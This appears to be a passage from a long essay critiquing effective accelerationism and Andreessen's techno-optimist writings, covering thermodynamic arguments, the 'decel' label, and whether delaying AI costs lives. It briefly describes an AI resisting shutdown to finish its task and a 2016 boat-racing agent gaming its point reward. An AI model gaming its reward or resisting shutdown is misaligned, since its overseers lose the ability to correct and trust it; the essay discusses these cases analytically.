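The theory applies to a system that has internal parts, has large-scale properties we can measure, exchanges heat with surroundings at a fixed temperature, and receives energy from an outside force that does work on it. A Petri dish in a warm bath qualifies if someone keeps shaking it. The Earth also qualifies, because sunlight drives it. The universe as a whole does not, because as far as we know nothing outside it supplies it with energy.

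England begins with a result that G. E. Crooks published in 1999, which compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backwards:

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^ΔS

Here ΔS is the entropy the process releases into its surroundings, expressed as a pure number. If ΔS is 10, the forward process is about 22,000 times as likely as the reverse. Friction stops billiard balls rolling on a table and warms the cloth very slightly, and nobody has ever seen that heat set the balls moving again.

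England then asks which of two possible end states a system is more likely to reach from the same starting point. Four things matter:

- how close each end state is to thermal equilibrium, with the closer one more likely
- how easily each process could spontaneously run backwards, with the more reversible one more likely
- how much work each process dissipates as heat on average, with the more dissipative one more likely
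- how consistent that dissipation is across the different routes to the end state, with the more consistent one more likely

Only the third item supports e/acc's argument. All else being equal, a system tends towards states that dissipate more energy, but the other three items can outweigh this tendency.

The essayist tests this on a tree, sealed off with its soil so that only light and heat can pass. Sunlight that reaches the leaves becomes sugar and then heat. If the tree were dead, the same sunlight would warm the soil directly, so the total dissipation would be about the same, and equilibrium favours the dead tree. The calculation is rough because leaves and bare soil don't absorb exactly the same share of light, but a small difference in reflectivity doesn't amount to a cosmic preference for forests.

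The same holds for the whole planet. Earth takes in sunlight and radiates heat whether or not anything lives on it. Mercury is smaller but much closer to the Sun, so it receives and dissipates roughly as much solar energy in total, and it is lifeless. To find out whether a given planet favours life, we would have to study its chemistry in detail, with or without England's equation.

At larger scales, the entropy argument counts against e/acc. Nearly all the entropy in the observable universe belongs to its outer horizon and to black holes, and stars contribute forty-four orders of magnitude less than the largest source. Bacteria would need to double 223 times to match the entropy of the stars alone, and by then the colony would weigh about as much as all the ordinary matter in the observable universe. Throwing the bacteria's food into any realistic black hole would create more entropy than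 letting them eat it, so someone who wanted to maximise entropy would give up on civilisation and feed black holes instead.

Verdon has an answer to this. By the end of the *Notes*, the goal is a bigger and smarter civilisation that turns free energy into "utility", which a black hole doesn't produce. But the thermodynamics at the start was about turning free energy into entropy, so it doesn't show that the universe favours this new goal.

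Some of e/acc's supporters don't rely on Jeremy England's physics either. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023), a transhumanist since the 1990s agrees that we should align ourselves with the will of the universe. But he thinks that explaining the origins of life and consciousness will take a new physics, which may look little like the current one.

### Does a tendency in nature give anyone a reason to act?

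Even if England's theory applied to the whole universe, it would not follow that anyone ought to help along the process it describes. One reader of the *Notes* replied with the story of a doctor who won't treat a middle-aged woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her body should provide nutrients for younger living things. The LessWrong essayist points out that infant death was natural too, and we have done our best to stop it.

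The essayist also notes that people can't choose whether to obey gravity. If we have a choice about acceleration, then it isn't that sort of law. The founders of e/acc have never quite settled whether we do. If the engine of technocapital cannot be stopped, then decels are harmless and a movement against them is unnecessary. But Verdon has also written, as Dodds reports, that "acceleration or death are the only two options", which implies that decels could win.

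A defender of e/acc can drop the cosmic language and offer the argument as practical advice. Organisms and societies that stop adapting tend to lose out to those that don't, so people who want their society to last should keep it adapting. This version starts from something most people already want. Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist who supports e/acc but has little use for its theology, makes a similar case, saying that progress "can only be cured by more progress". He expects growth to pay for repairing whatever damage it does.

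I think this is the best version of the argument, but it relies entirely on the wish to survive. People who want humans to survive have a reason to accelerate AI only if doing so makes survival more likely. Verdon and bayeslord can't assume that it does, especially as they write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

### Markets, variety and control

Verdon has called capitalism "the most powerful form of information technology known to man". In a post that Mother Jones quotes, he called giving to charity "a waste" because a charity is not a growing organism like a corporation, and told people to invest in start-ups instead.

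Markets process information very well, but they respond to what people will pay for. A company can drain an oilfield, poison a river and still succeed in the market, even if civilisation is worse off. Capitalism could be intelligent without having good goals. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, describes capitalism much as Verdon does. He expects AI companies to align "not with human values but with the continued evolution of this technocapital system", and this worries him.

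The *Notes* support the claim about variety with a theorem of the geneticist Ronald Fisher. Roughly, it states that natural selection raises a population's average fitness faster when its members' inherited fitness varies more. If every member is identical, selection has no differences to act on. Verdon and bayeslord apply this to "any collection of organisms", including companies and governments.

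Fitness in Fisher's sense just means leaving more descendants, which a virus can do very well. Selection works by eliminating the less fit, so it needs a population that can survive some losses. That makes it a reasonable way to find the best restaurants or battery designs, but a terrible way to find out whether an AI is safe if a failure could kill everyone, because there is only one human civilisation.

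Valuing variety isn't an argument against all regulation either. In another footnote, Verdon and bayeslord hope for an "archipelago" of new states that try different forms of government and compete for members. Some of those states might choose strict rules for AI, and by the logic of the *Notes*, the others should welcome the experiment. Only a worldwide halt would eliminate the variety, though some safety advocates do want one.

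The argument about control is the strongest part of the *Notes*. It doesn't depend on the thermodynamics, and the record of Soviet planning supports it. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in the 1940s that knowledge of what people need and can supply is scattered among millions of people, so no planner could collect it, while prices let everyone use it. Verdon and bayeslord add several points in engineering terms. They say that regulators consider only the most immediate consequences of their actions, that information decays as it passes up a hierarchy, and that corruption at the top harms the whole system. They also say that even total surveillance wouldn't help much, because human language is too simple to describe a system so chaotic.

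But Hayek was arguing against the planning of whole economies. A rule that developers must test a powerful model before releasing it doesn't require anyone to know what the economy should produce. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek said that bans on certain poisons, or special precautions for their use, were fully compatible with competition. Verdon and bayeslord also say that top-down control loses to an adaptive system only "on sufficiently long timescales", so their argument is a weak objection to a six-month pause.

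This argument is also in some tension with what Verdon says about AI. According to Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, he has put the chance of an existential catastrophe from artificial general intelligence at "zero or near zero". That is a very confident forecast about the sort of system that, according to the *Notes*, nobody can model.

Accelerationists could answer that they don't need a forecast, because a free society notices its mistakes and corrects them. I suspect nearly all AI safety advocates would agree about most technologies. The advocates disagree about AI because they think one mistake might be impossible to correct, and accelerationists can't refute that by citing Hayek or thermodynamics.

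### Where "decel" came from

In 2022 Verdon and bayeslord wrote about "proponents of deceleration" rather than "decels". The word "decel" was in use by early October 2023, when the economist Noah Smith called it "a derogatory slang word used by the e/acc community" in *Don't be a decel*, published on Noahpinion.

"Decel" is a natural abbreviation, but it also sounds like "incel", short for "involuntary celibate", a name now associated with misogynistic internet forums. According to Prospect's *The secret language of incels*, a woman called Alana founded a website for lonely people and shortened the phrase to "invcels", which later became "incel". Internet users then coined other words with the same ending, such as "volcel" for someone who is celibate by choice.

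The resemblance between "decel" and "incel" may have started as an accident, but people noticed it. By December 2023 Santiago Cortés was listing "safetycels" alongside decels. "Safetycel" isn't short for anything, so the joke only works if the reader hears "incel" in it. Prospect observes that incel slang, like all slang, is about creating in-groups and out-groups. The media theorist Ruby Justice Thelot has made a similar point about e/acc, saying the label lets people in technology claim that they are doing good and "have a common enemy".

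The word "decel" soon spread beyond the dispute. On 20 November 2023, three days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, TechCrunch wrote about "decels", who were often technology people themselves. The following July, Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2024) quoted the article in a blog entry that defined a decel as someone who thinks AI and other new technologies are developing so fast that they will probably cause very serious problems, and that "progress should be deliberately slowed down".

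The entry doesn't mention that "decel" is an insult. Its definition also fits its own example badly, because TechCrunch had written that decels support building new AI and only ask for more caution.

### Who counts as a decel

People called "decels" want very different things. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told NBC Chicago that governments should be ready to halt AI indefinitely until the leading developers can "robustly demonstrate the safety of their systems". Signatories of the March 2023 open letter asked for a pause of at least six months. City AM's *Inside the techno-optimist cult influencing OpenAI's Sam Altman* defines "decels" as "pro AI regulators" and includes President Biden, whose executive order that autumn set new AI safety standards without halting development.

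Some of the people called "decels" want to slow down far more than AI. Santiago Cortés defines the term as "de-accelerationists/de-growthers", and the investor Joe Lonsdale, who interviewed Verdon for his podcast, describes e/acc as a counterforce to "the degrowth and doomer movements". Degrowth advocates think rich countries should shrink their production and consumption, mainly for ecological reasons, and AI is a side issue for many of them.

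Effective altruists, who make up a large share of the people worried about AI, mostly reject degrowth. *Pausing AI vs degrowth in rich countries*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses them of dismissing it on the grounds that growth is good and stopping it is impossible anyway, the same two arguments accelerationists use to dismiss a pause in AI. The word "decel" therefore covers both degrowth supporters and effective altruists worried about AI, though the two groups disagree about economic growth.

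Smith uses the word more broadly than anyone, applying it to anti-vaccine activists, opponents of solar power, the anti-nuclear movement of the 1970s, and people who are afraid that AI will take their jobs. He says most of them wouldn't think of themselves as decels, but their attitudes "end up working in that direction". Robert Atkinson similarly shifted from judging motives to judging effects when he conceded that Elon Musk was not a Luddite.

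Judging people by their effects has some merit, since a company waiting for permission to release a product loses the same amount of time whether a degrowth activist or a safety tester is delaying it. But then all of their effects should count. Someone who wants faster approval for vaccines, more nuclear reactors and safety tests for the most powerful AI models would speed up more technologies than they would slow down.

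A reader who replied to Smith on Noahpinion (2023) listed prominent scientists and executives, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Altman, who had said that the worst risks of AI deserve the same care as pandemics and nuclear war. The reader wrote that ignoring real dangers "isn't 'owning the decels'" and is just as childish as the people Smith was complaining about.

Bayeslord has been more careful than many who use the word "decel". He told his followers that he didn't want to see another tweet claiming that e/acc opposed alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. "We think reliability engineering is valuable work", he wrote, according to The New Atlantis, though he also wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". On that account, people who work on making AI safe aren't decels, though those who want the law to require it might be.

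Some people fit neither label. Christine Parthemore, a former Pentagon official, told NBC Chicago that AI could cause "mass scale death" if it oversaw nuclear weapons, and that this risk needs immediate attention. She then said that slowing down was "not part of the solution set".

"Decel" is a fairer word than "Luddite" for people who signed the 2023 letter, since they did ask AI companies to slow down, but it is much less fair to someone who only wants a product tested.

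### What became of e/acc

E/acc was most visible in late 2023. That November, its supporters danced under a banner reading "ACCELERATE OR DIE" at a rave that Extropic co-sponsored. The musician Grimes was the DJ, although she said she deeply disagreed with the movement. Investors such as Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan put "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles. Critics still took the movement seriously in May 2025, when Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* described supporters who dismissed doubters as "decels" or "doomers".

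By 2026 the attitude seems to have spread further than the philosophy. Worth's *The Accelerationist and the Steward*, a column about a San Francisco conference of 6,000 AI builders, describes the real fight in AI as one among techno-optimists, no longer between optimists and doomers. It describes the accelerationist side as believing that the technology "will sort itself out given enough time, capital, and compute". This is one person's impression of one conference, where people had come to do business, but the belief is recognisably the conclusion of the *Notes* without the thermodynamic argument.

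## What does the Techno-Optimist Manifesto say about existential risk?

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), the best-known accelerationist text, uses the phrase "existential risk" once in about 5,200 words, in a list of bad ideas. Marc Andreessen, who co-created Mosaic, one of the first web browsers, and co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), posted it on the firm's website on 16 October 2023. He declared that "we are being lied to" about technology and invited readers to join him in defending it.

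Andreessen ended with a list of 56 "patron saints", whose work he recommended in place of footnotes. The first two are Beff Jezos and bayeslord, the founders of e/acc, but he left out their arguments from thermodynamics and built his case mostly on economics.

### The case for growth

Andreessen argues in roughly this order:

1. Growth is good. Societies are like sharks and must "grow or die". Without growth, people fight over what already exists, and decline follows.
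2. Growth has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Rich countries are losing population and resource use has limits, so technology is the only source that lasts.
3. Free markets are the best way to develop technology, for Hayek's reason that no planner knows enough. Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus for the finding that inventors capture about 2% of the value they create. The other 98% goes to everyone else, which he calls philanthropy at a ratio of 50 to 1.
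4. Technology and markets reinforce each other. Cheaper goods leave people with money to spend, which creates demand for new products, which employ more people and machines. He calls this the "techno-capital machine", a name he credits to Nick Land, and defines accelerationism as the deliberate effort to keep it running.
5. Intelligence and energy are the machine's main inputs. AI will supply intelligence, and nuclear power will supply energy. Andreessen calls AI a "universal problem solver" and expects goods to become as cheap as pencils, on a planet that could support 50 billion people or more.

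Much of this is ordinary economics. Robert Solow's standard 1956 growth model also implies that income per person can rise in the long run only as fast as technology improves. The statistician Nate Silver counted about 108 claims in the manifesto and agreed with 84 percent of them. Among other things, he objected to Andreessen's accelerationism when it comes to existential risk from AI.

The figure from Nordhaus is less comforting than Andreessen makes it sound. If inventors receive only a small share of the good their inventions do, they may also bear only a small share of the harm. Nordhaus, another of the patron saints, won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, where the price of burning coal leaves out most of the damage.

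Andreessen's most important claim for existential risk is that there is no material problem, "whether created by nature or by technology", that more technology cannot solve. His examples are starvation and the Green Revolution, darkness and electric light, cold and indoor heating, heat and air conditioning, isolation and the internet, and pandemics and vaccines. In each case people lived with the problem, often for thousands of years, until someone solved it. The examples are good evidence about problems that a civilisation can survive, but they are weak evidence about whether technology would fix an existential disaster, which by definition a civilisation can't survive.

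### Twelve names for an enemy

Near the end, in a part called "The Enemy", Andreessen writes that his enemies are "not bad people" but bad ideas. He says a "mass demoralization campaign" has been running for six decades, "against technology and against life", and gives twelve names under which it operates. "Existential risk" comes first. The others fall into three groups:

- **Environment and development:** "sustainability", "Sustainable Development Goals", "Precautionary Principle", "de-growth" and "the limits of growth"
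- **Business:** "ESG" (environmental, social and governance standards for investors), "social responsibility", "stakeholder capitalism" and "risk management"
- **Technology companies:** "trust and safety" (the work of keeping abuse off online platforms) and "tech ethics"

The twelve phrases are hard to see as one campaign. The Sustainable Development Goals, which the United Nations adopted in 2015, include a target of at least 7% annual economic growth for the poorest countries, and supporters of degrowth attack the goals for this reason. Andreessen offers no evidence that the people behind the phrases work together, beyond saying that many of the ideas derive from Communism.

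Andreessen also doesn't stick to the distinction between bad ideas and bad people. Earlier in the manifesto he calls deaths that a delayed AI could have prevented "a form of murder". In "The Enemy" itself he accuses people, not just ideas, when he writes of a "nihilistic wish, so trendy among our elites", for fewer people and more suffering. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) judged that his passage on AI and medicine would have made a powerful argument if he had stopped there instead of adding an enemies list.

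Andreessen thinks that people "captured" by these ideas suffer from *ressentiment*, Nietzsche's term for the bitterness of weak people who cannot beat the strong and so redefine strength as wickedness. This diagnosis is a poor fit for some of the most prominent people who fear AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for the methods that made today's AI possible, and it isn't obvious whose success they would resent. Perhaps Andreessen had the wider public in mind. But even an accurate diagnosis wouldn't settle whether AI is dangerous, because a bitter person's fear can still be correct.

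### Why there is no argument that AI is safe

Andreessen promises that he and his allies "will explain" to frightened people that their fears are unwarranted, but he gives no explanation. Instead, he asserts that humans "will always be the masters of technology" and that "all the machines work for us", and says he believes in neither Utopia nor Apocalypse. AI safety advocates doubt that humans will remain the masters of machines more capable than they are, so these assertions don't answer their concern.

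The omission probably has several causes. A manifesto is a statement of belief, and few contain careful arguments. Andreessen treated "existential risk" as another name for hostility to technology, which gave him more reason to ask why people talk about the risk than whether it was real. By rejecting the Precautionary Principle, he also put the burden of proof on the critics, so he did not have to show that anything was safe. He had also made his argument about AI four months earlier.

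### The argument that AI has no wants

In June 2023, Andreessen told the writer Ben Thompson that he was responding to a "hysterical freakout" that had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*). In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen considered five fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, or help bad people do bad things. He rejected the first four and accepted the last.

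Andreessen argues that the fear of AI killing us rests on a category error, the mistake of giving something a property that things of its kind can't have. Animals fight to survive because billions of years of evolution shaped them to. AI, he says, did not evolve and isn't alive. It is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. He concludes that it has no goals and "doesn't want to kill you", any more than a toaster does.

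The usual reply separates two meanings of "want". One is to feel a desire, and Andreessen may well be right that no AI does. The other is to choose actions by how well they bring about some result, and to choose different ones when something gets in the way. A chess program has no feelings about winning, but it will take your queen and look for another line of attack if you block the first, so you would play worse against it if you assumed it wasn't trying to win.

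Goals in this second sense are enough to cause harm. Bostrom's machine turns the solar system into a calculator to finish a calculation, without any ill will toward its victims. A machine also doesn't need a survival instinct to resist being switched off. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who replied to the Luddite Award, often points out that a robot sent to fetch coffee can't fetch it if it has been switched off. If its designers specified only the coffee, resisting shutdown helps it complete the task.

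Training can produce behaviour of this kind, as evolution does. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI rewarded a program for scoring points in a boat-racing video game. It found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets as they reappeared, while crashing into other boats and catching fire. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players did on average. The researchers had rewarded points when they meant to reward racing, and nobody had given the program a desire to circle the lagoon.

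The boat example undercuts Andreessen's claim that AI can't be dangerous because it isn't alive. It doesn't prove that AI is dangerous, since the boat harmed nobody. The remaining factual questions are whether developers will train systems that pursue far-reaching goals, whether those goals will be the intended ones, and whether anyone will notice a mismatch in time. Andreessen called the whole fear a category error instead of arguing that the answers are reassuring.

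Even some of Andreessen's admirers noticed the gap in his argument. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, from Point Nine, another venture capital firm, praises him as a legend but says his claim that AI doesn't want anything deserves a prize for "compressing the largest number of questionable assumptions" into one sentence. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, doesn't believe there is any plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he found no argument for that conclusion in it. Jacobs also noted that Andreessen first promises every child an AI tutor that is "infinitely compassionate" and offers "the machine version of infinite love", then a few pages later answers the suggestion that AI might do harm by describing it as only code.

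Andreessen has a better point about testing. He asks what would falsify the claim that AI might kill everyone, and how we would know that we were entering a danger zone. Safety advocates can't run an experiment to see whether AI kills everyone, and a warning that no observation could weaken would deserve little attention. But they can test the steps leading up to it, such as whether a system deceives the people who evaluate it or interferes with attempts to shut it down. The same standard applies to Andreessen's claim that AI doesn't have goals, which can't be tested if no behaviour, however goal-directed, would change his mind.

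Andreessen also questions his opponents' motives, which he says he wouldn't normally do. He calls some of them "Bootleggers" who profit from regulation and says others belong to a millenarian cult, in which a small devout group foresees a coming transformation of the world. The resemblance is real, but the same accusation could be made against his own side. He later wrote of an "intelligence takeoff" and called AI "our Philosopher's Stone", and the political scientist Henry Farrell described the manifesto as a "Nicene creed for the cult of progress".

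The June essay differs most from the October manifesto on the fifth fear. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world* (2023), Andreessen agrees that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do terrible things. He thinks a ban would be futile because AI is only "math and code", which anyone can obtain. He sees the greatest risk as being that "China wins global AI dominance" and the West does not (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023).

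The manifesto doesn't make the point about misuse or mention China. Yet misuse could cause an existential catastrophe whether or not machines want anything. If AI could help a terrorist group engineer a deadly enough virus, the toaster comparison would be irrelevant, because the terrorists would be the ones who wanted to cause harm.

### Does the history hold up?

The manifesto, published in October 2023, describes a six-decade campaign "against technology," which would have begun in about 1963. Bostrom didn't give "existential risk" its current meaning until 2002, and as a transhumanist he was far from being "against technology."

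The fear itself is older than the campaign. Two of Andreessen's patron saints published warnings about it in 1955:

- **Bertrand Russell** wrote a manifesto with Albert Einstein's support, warning that a war with hydrogen bombs might put an end to the human race. He later became the first president of Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. As early as 1924, in *Icarus*, he had feared that science would give more power to ruling groups without making people happier.
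- **John von Neumann** published "Can We Survive Technology?", in which he argued that technology was outgrowing the planet. He worried about nuclear weapons and also about deliberate control of the climate, which he thought could cause conflicts of a new kind.

A third patron saint, Ray Kurzweil, is the best-known proponent of the Singularity. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he devoted a long chapter to the dangers of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI. The same year, he and the computer scientist Bill Joy condemned the publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome, which they saw as the design of a weapon of mass destruction.

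Andreessen can still claim von Neumann and Kurzweil as allies on policy. Von Neumann thought it was impossible to separate useful techniques from harmful ones and that banning technology wouldn't work. "For progress there is no cure," he wrote, and he put his hope in patience, flexibility and intelligence. Kurzweil favours defensive technology over giving up whole fields of research. But both men loved technology while taking seriously the possibility that it could destroy civilisation, and Andreessen's list of enemies doesn't account for people who do both. He does quote von Neumann in the June essay, but only to joke about Robert Oppenheimer's guilt over the atomic bomb. The manifesto lists Oppenheimer, whose bombs were real, beside Frankenstein and the Terminator as a version of the Prometheus myth.

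### Was the Precautionary Principle invented to stop nuclear power?

The Precautionary Principle is roughly the idea that people should guard against serious harm before science has proved it will happen. Andreessen says the principle was meant to prevent the large-scale use of civilian nuclear power, and he calls preventing it perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime.

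The precautionary principle takes its name from the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, and some accounts trace the idea to German legal thought of the 1930s about good household management. It became a working rule of West German environmental law in the 1970s. The Federal Immission Control Act of 1974, which dealt mainly with air pollution and noise, required industrial plant operators to take precautions by limiting emissions as far as current technology allowed. In the early 1980s Germans feared that acid rain was killing their forests, and the government imposed strict limits on sulphur from large power stations. Most of that sulphur came from coal, which nuclear power would have replaced.

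German nuclear law also required precaution, which is the best evidence for Andreessen's account of the precautionary principle's origin, but the history doesn't support that account. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1959, a reactor could get a licence only if its operator had taken the precautions that the current state of science and technology called for. But one stated aim of the act was to promote nuclear energy. When opponents challenged the law over a fast-breeder reactor at Kalkar, the Federal Constitutional Court upheld it in 1978, ruling that citizens must accept the small risk that remains after proper precautions.

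Andreessen has a stronger case about how people have since used precautionary arguments. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023 while it was still burning coal, which kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does. People who consider the dangers of a new technology but ignore those of the old one can cause deaths in the name of safety.

Whether the precautionary principle "would have prevented virtually all progress" since the discovery of fire depends on the version. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says only that a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. That version would hardly have prevented the use of fire. A stronger version, from a 1998 conference at Wingspread in Wisconsin, requires people who propose an activity to prove it harmless. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein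 has argued that strong versions forbid everything, including precautions, because those carry risks too.

A person can worry about existential risk without accepting the strong version of the precautionary principle. Bostrom's 2002 paper proposed a different rule, "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster. Someone following it has to weigh the dangers of going without a technology against the dangers of building it, and might support a technology that a strict precautionary rule would forbid. The two ideas can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about a technology, although Andreessen treats them as names for the same campaign.

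### How readers received it

Several technology executives welcomed the manifesto, including Tobias Lütke of Shopify and Brian Armstrong of Coinbase. The economics writer James Pethokoukis, who had published a book praising techno-optimism two weeks earlier, defended it in *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics*, published in Faster, Please! He blamed the hostile reviews on journalists who had spent too long absorbing "silly tales of 'late capitalism'".

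Much of the criticism was about tone. Roberts (2023) found the manifesto more notable for its style than its substance, and Fortune (2023) called it a political and economic tract mostly about bashing opponents. Disconnect described techno-optimism as a religion with Silicon Valley's leaders as its prophets, and said the pitch might have worked fifteen years earlier, before people had lived with what the industry went on to build.

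The critics who share Andreessen's hopes for technology are more relevant to the charge of betrayal. The AI researcher and entrepreneur Gary Marcus wrote, "I am a techno-optimist, too," but said that long-term optimism doesn't oblige anyone to ignore risks, Fortune (2023) reported. In *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, he admired the optimism but faulted the certainty, writing that Andreessen had cited 56 allies "and nobody who disagrees". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin, both technology enthusiasts, also wrote replies, and Andreessen blocked Patel on Twitter.

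Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, expressed Andreessen's view of AI at a conference that same week, but without a list of enemies. He acknowledged people's fears, told those who wanted to stop AI that they were wrong, and said AI was part of the solution.

Later readers have mostly treated the manifesto as a political document. Artefacts of Writing's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto revisited* (2025) recommends reading it as ideology rather than philosophy, and criticises Andreessen for giving no account of redistribution or democratic oversight. The criticism is a little unfair on redistribution, because he writes that markets create the wealth that pays for social welfare programmes, though he never explains who would decide how to share that wealth.

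Andreessen's firm continues to promote both texts. On 1 January 2026 it reposted an October 2023 conversation in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) answered listeners' questions about the manifesto. It has also re-released *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (a16z, 2023), a discussion of the June essay, with a summary that still calls fears of existential catastrophe "misplaced".

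## Does slowing AI cost lives?

Andreessen's manifesto claims that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls the resulting deaths "a form of murder", a line Fortune picked out on the day the manifesto appeared. The word "murder" is extravagant, but it rests on the accelerationists' best moral argument. People die every day of diseases that nobody can cure yet. If advanced AI would find cures sooner, each year of delay lets some people die who would otherwise have lived, and anyone who wants the delay should be able to justify it to them.

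This argument starts from a premise many AI safety advocates share, that AI could do a lot for medicine. Yudkowsky and Bostrom came out of a movement that hoped technology would end ageing, so they can't easily deny it. The argument also doesn't depend on thermodynamics or on a theory about anybody's motives.

### Is it a form of murder?

Someone who supports a pause in AI development at most lets cancer patients die, rather than killing them. Many philosophers think that killing is worse than letting die, other things being equal. James Rachels attacked this view in 1975 with a pair of cases. One man drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Another goes in to do the same, finds that the child has slipped and is already drowning, and watches. Hardly anyone thinks the second man is much better than the first.

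Accelerationists can add that a regulator actively blocks help rather than merely failing to give it. Holding back a lifeguard while a swimmer drowns is worse than failing to swim out yourself, and a law against building a life-saving AI looks more like holding back the lifeguard.

But if the lifeguard wants to use a method that might drown everyone on the beach, holding him back could be right, even though the swimmer may die. Drug regulators face a milder version of this choice. The trials they require delay medicines that turn out to work, and some patients die waiting. Economists have criticized these delays for decades. Few people call the trials murder, because they also keep out drugs that would have killed people, and nobody knows beforehand which drugs those are.

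The distinction between killing and letting die favours caution, because people whose AI caused a catastrophe would have killed others who never agreed to the risk, whereas people who wrongly delayed AI would only have let others die. Andreessen could reply, with Rachels, that only the number of deaths matters. But he would then have to give full weight to the deaths AI might cause, which Fortune asked about when the manifesto came out. Fortune also asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. The pause proposed in the 2023 open letter, for example, would not have covered specialised medical tools. This answers only part of the accelerationists' complaint, though, because they expect the largest medical gains to come from general systems.

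### The precedent of nuclear power

Nuclear power is the accelerationists' best example of caution that cost lives. *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, a 2013 paper by the climate scientists Kharecha and Hansen, estimated how many people would have died if fossil fuels had generated the world's nuclear electricity between 1971 and 2009. They assumed that coal would have replaced about 95% of it and gas the rest, then multiplied the electricity by the deaths each source causes per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution: about 28.7 for coal, 2.8 for gas and 0.074 for nuclear power.

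They concluded that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths, roughly 370 times the 4,900 or so it had caused. Reactors in Germany alone had prevented about 117,000. These are central estimates, and the true death rate from coal could be four times higher or lower. They calculated that nuclear power could prevent between 420,000 and 7.04 million more deaths by 2050, depending mostly on whether it replaced gas or coal. Replying to a critic in *Response to comment by Rabilloud*, they wrote that efforts to undermine nuclear energy carry "a heavy cost in human lives", however uncomfortable that is for well-intentioned environmentalists.

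Their main figure is the number of lives that working reactors saved, which isn't the same as the number lost because nobody built more. Later researchers came closer to measuring the lives lost. Peter Lang estimated in 2017 that up to 9.5 million people would have lived if nuclear power had kept getting cheaper and spreading as it did before the 1970s, which is a generous assumption. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's decision to phase out its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. In Japan, Matthew Neidell and colleagues found that switching off reactors raised electricity prices, so people heated their homes less, and the resulting deaths in cold weather outnumbered those from the accident.

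So fear of a technology can kill people without anyone noticing, and fear of nuclear power probably did. The precedent is a weaker guide to AI, because researchers could count these deaths only after reactors and coal plants had run side by side for decades, and nobody has comparable figures for an AI that doesn't exist yet. Kharecha and Hansen also left out deaths that might follow from the spread of weapons-grade material, the part of the nuclear story that most resembles existential risk, because the uncertainty was too large for a meaningful number.

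### A worked example

Whether slowing AI saves lives on balance depends heavily on how much it reduces the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a third of those deaths, a year's delay would result in 20 million preventable deaths. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 82 million lives on average across the possible outcomes. By this rough estimate, a delay that cuts the risk by one point would save more lives than it loses if it lasts less than about four years.

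In general:

break-even delay = (cut in extinction risk × population) / (yearly deaths × share AI would prevent)

The number of yearly deaths is well known and hardly changes the answer. The other inputs matter a great deal:

| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Delay cuts risk by 0.1 points | By 1 point | By 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.7 years | 27 years | 137 years |
| One third | 5 months | 4.1 years | 20 years |
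| All | 7 weeks | 1.4 years | 6.8 years |

On the middle assumption, the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter would result in 10 million deaths. To save as many lives as it lost, the pause would need to cut the risk of extinction by about an eighth of a percentage point. Someone who thinks the risk is 10% might well believe that six months of safety research could do that, but someone who puts it near zero, as Verdon does, can't believe it, because they think the entire risk is smaller than that.

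Each year of delay in AI eventually loses the world one year of its full benefits, even if new cures take years to reach patients. The delay pushes back the whole build-up of benefits, so the loss comes later but is no smaller. It is smaller only if medicine would have found the same cures without AI in the meantime.

The calculation also counts all deaths equally, though most people who die in a given year are old and extinction would kill children too. If the average patient AI saves gains ten years and the average victim of extinction loses forty, the break-even delay rises from four years to sixteen. If AI cures ageing, this adjustment no longer applies, because everyone would stand to gain or lose centuries.

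Counting future people changes the result more than anything else. About 130 million babies are born each year. At that rate, counting only people born over the next thousand years adds 1.3 billion expected lives to each percentage point of risk and lengthens the break-even delay to about 69 years.

The case for delay depends on delay reducing risk. A pause in which nobody learns anything about safety loses 20 million lives a year without reducing the risk, and one that gives the lead to a more careless developer could both lose lives and increase the risk. The two sides tend to argue about whether delay is monstrous or responsible, but they mostly disagree about how much a year of delay would reduce the risk.

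### Astronomical waste

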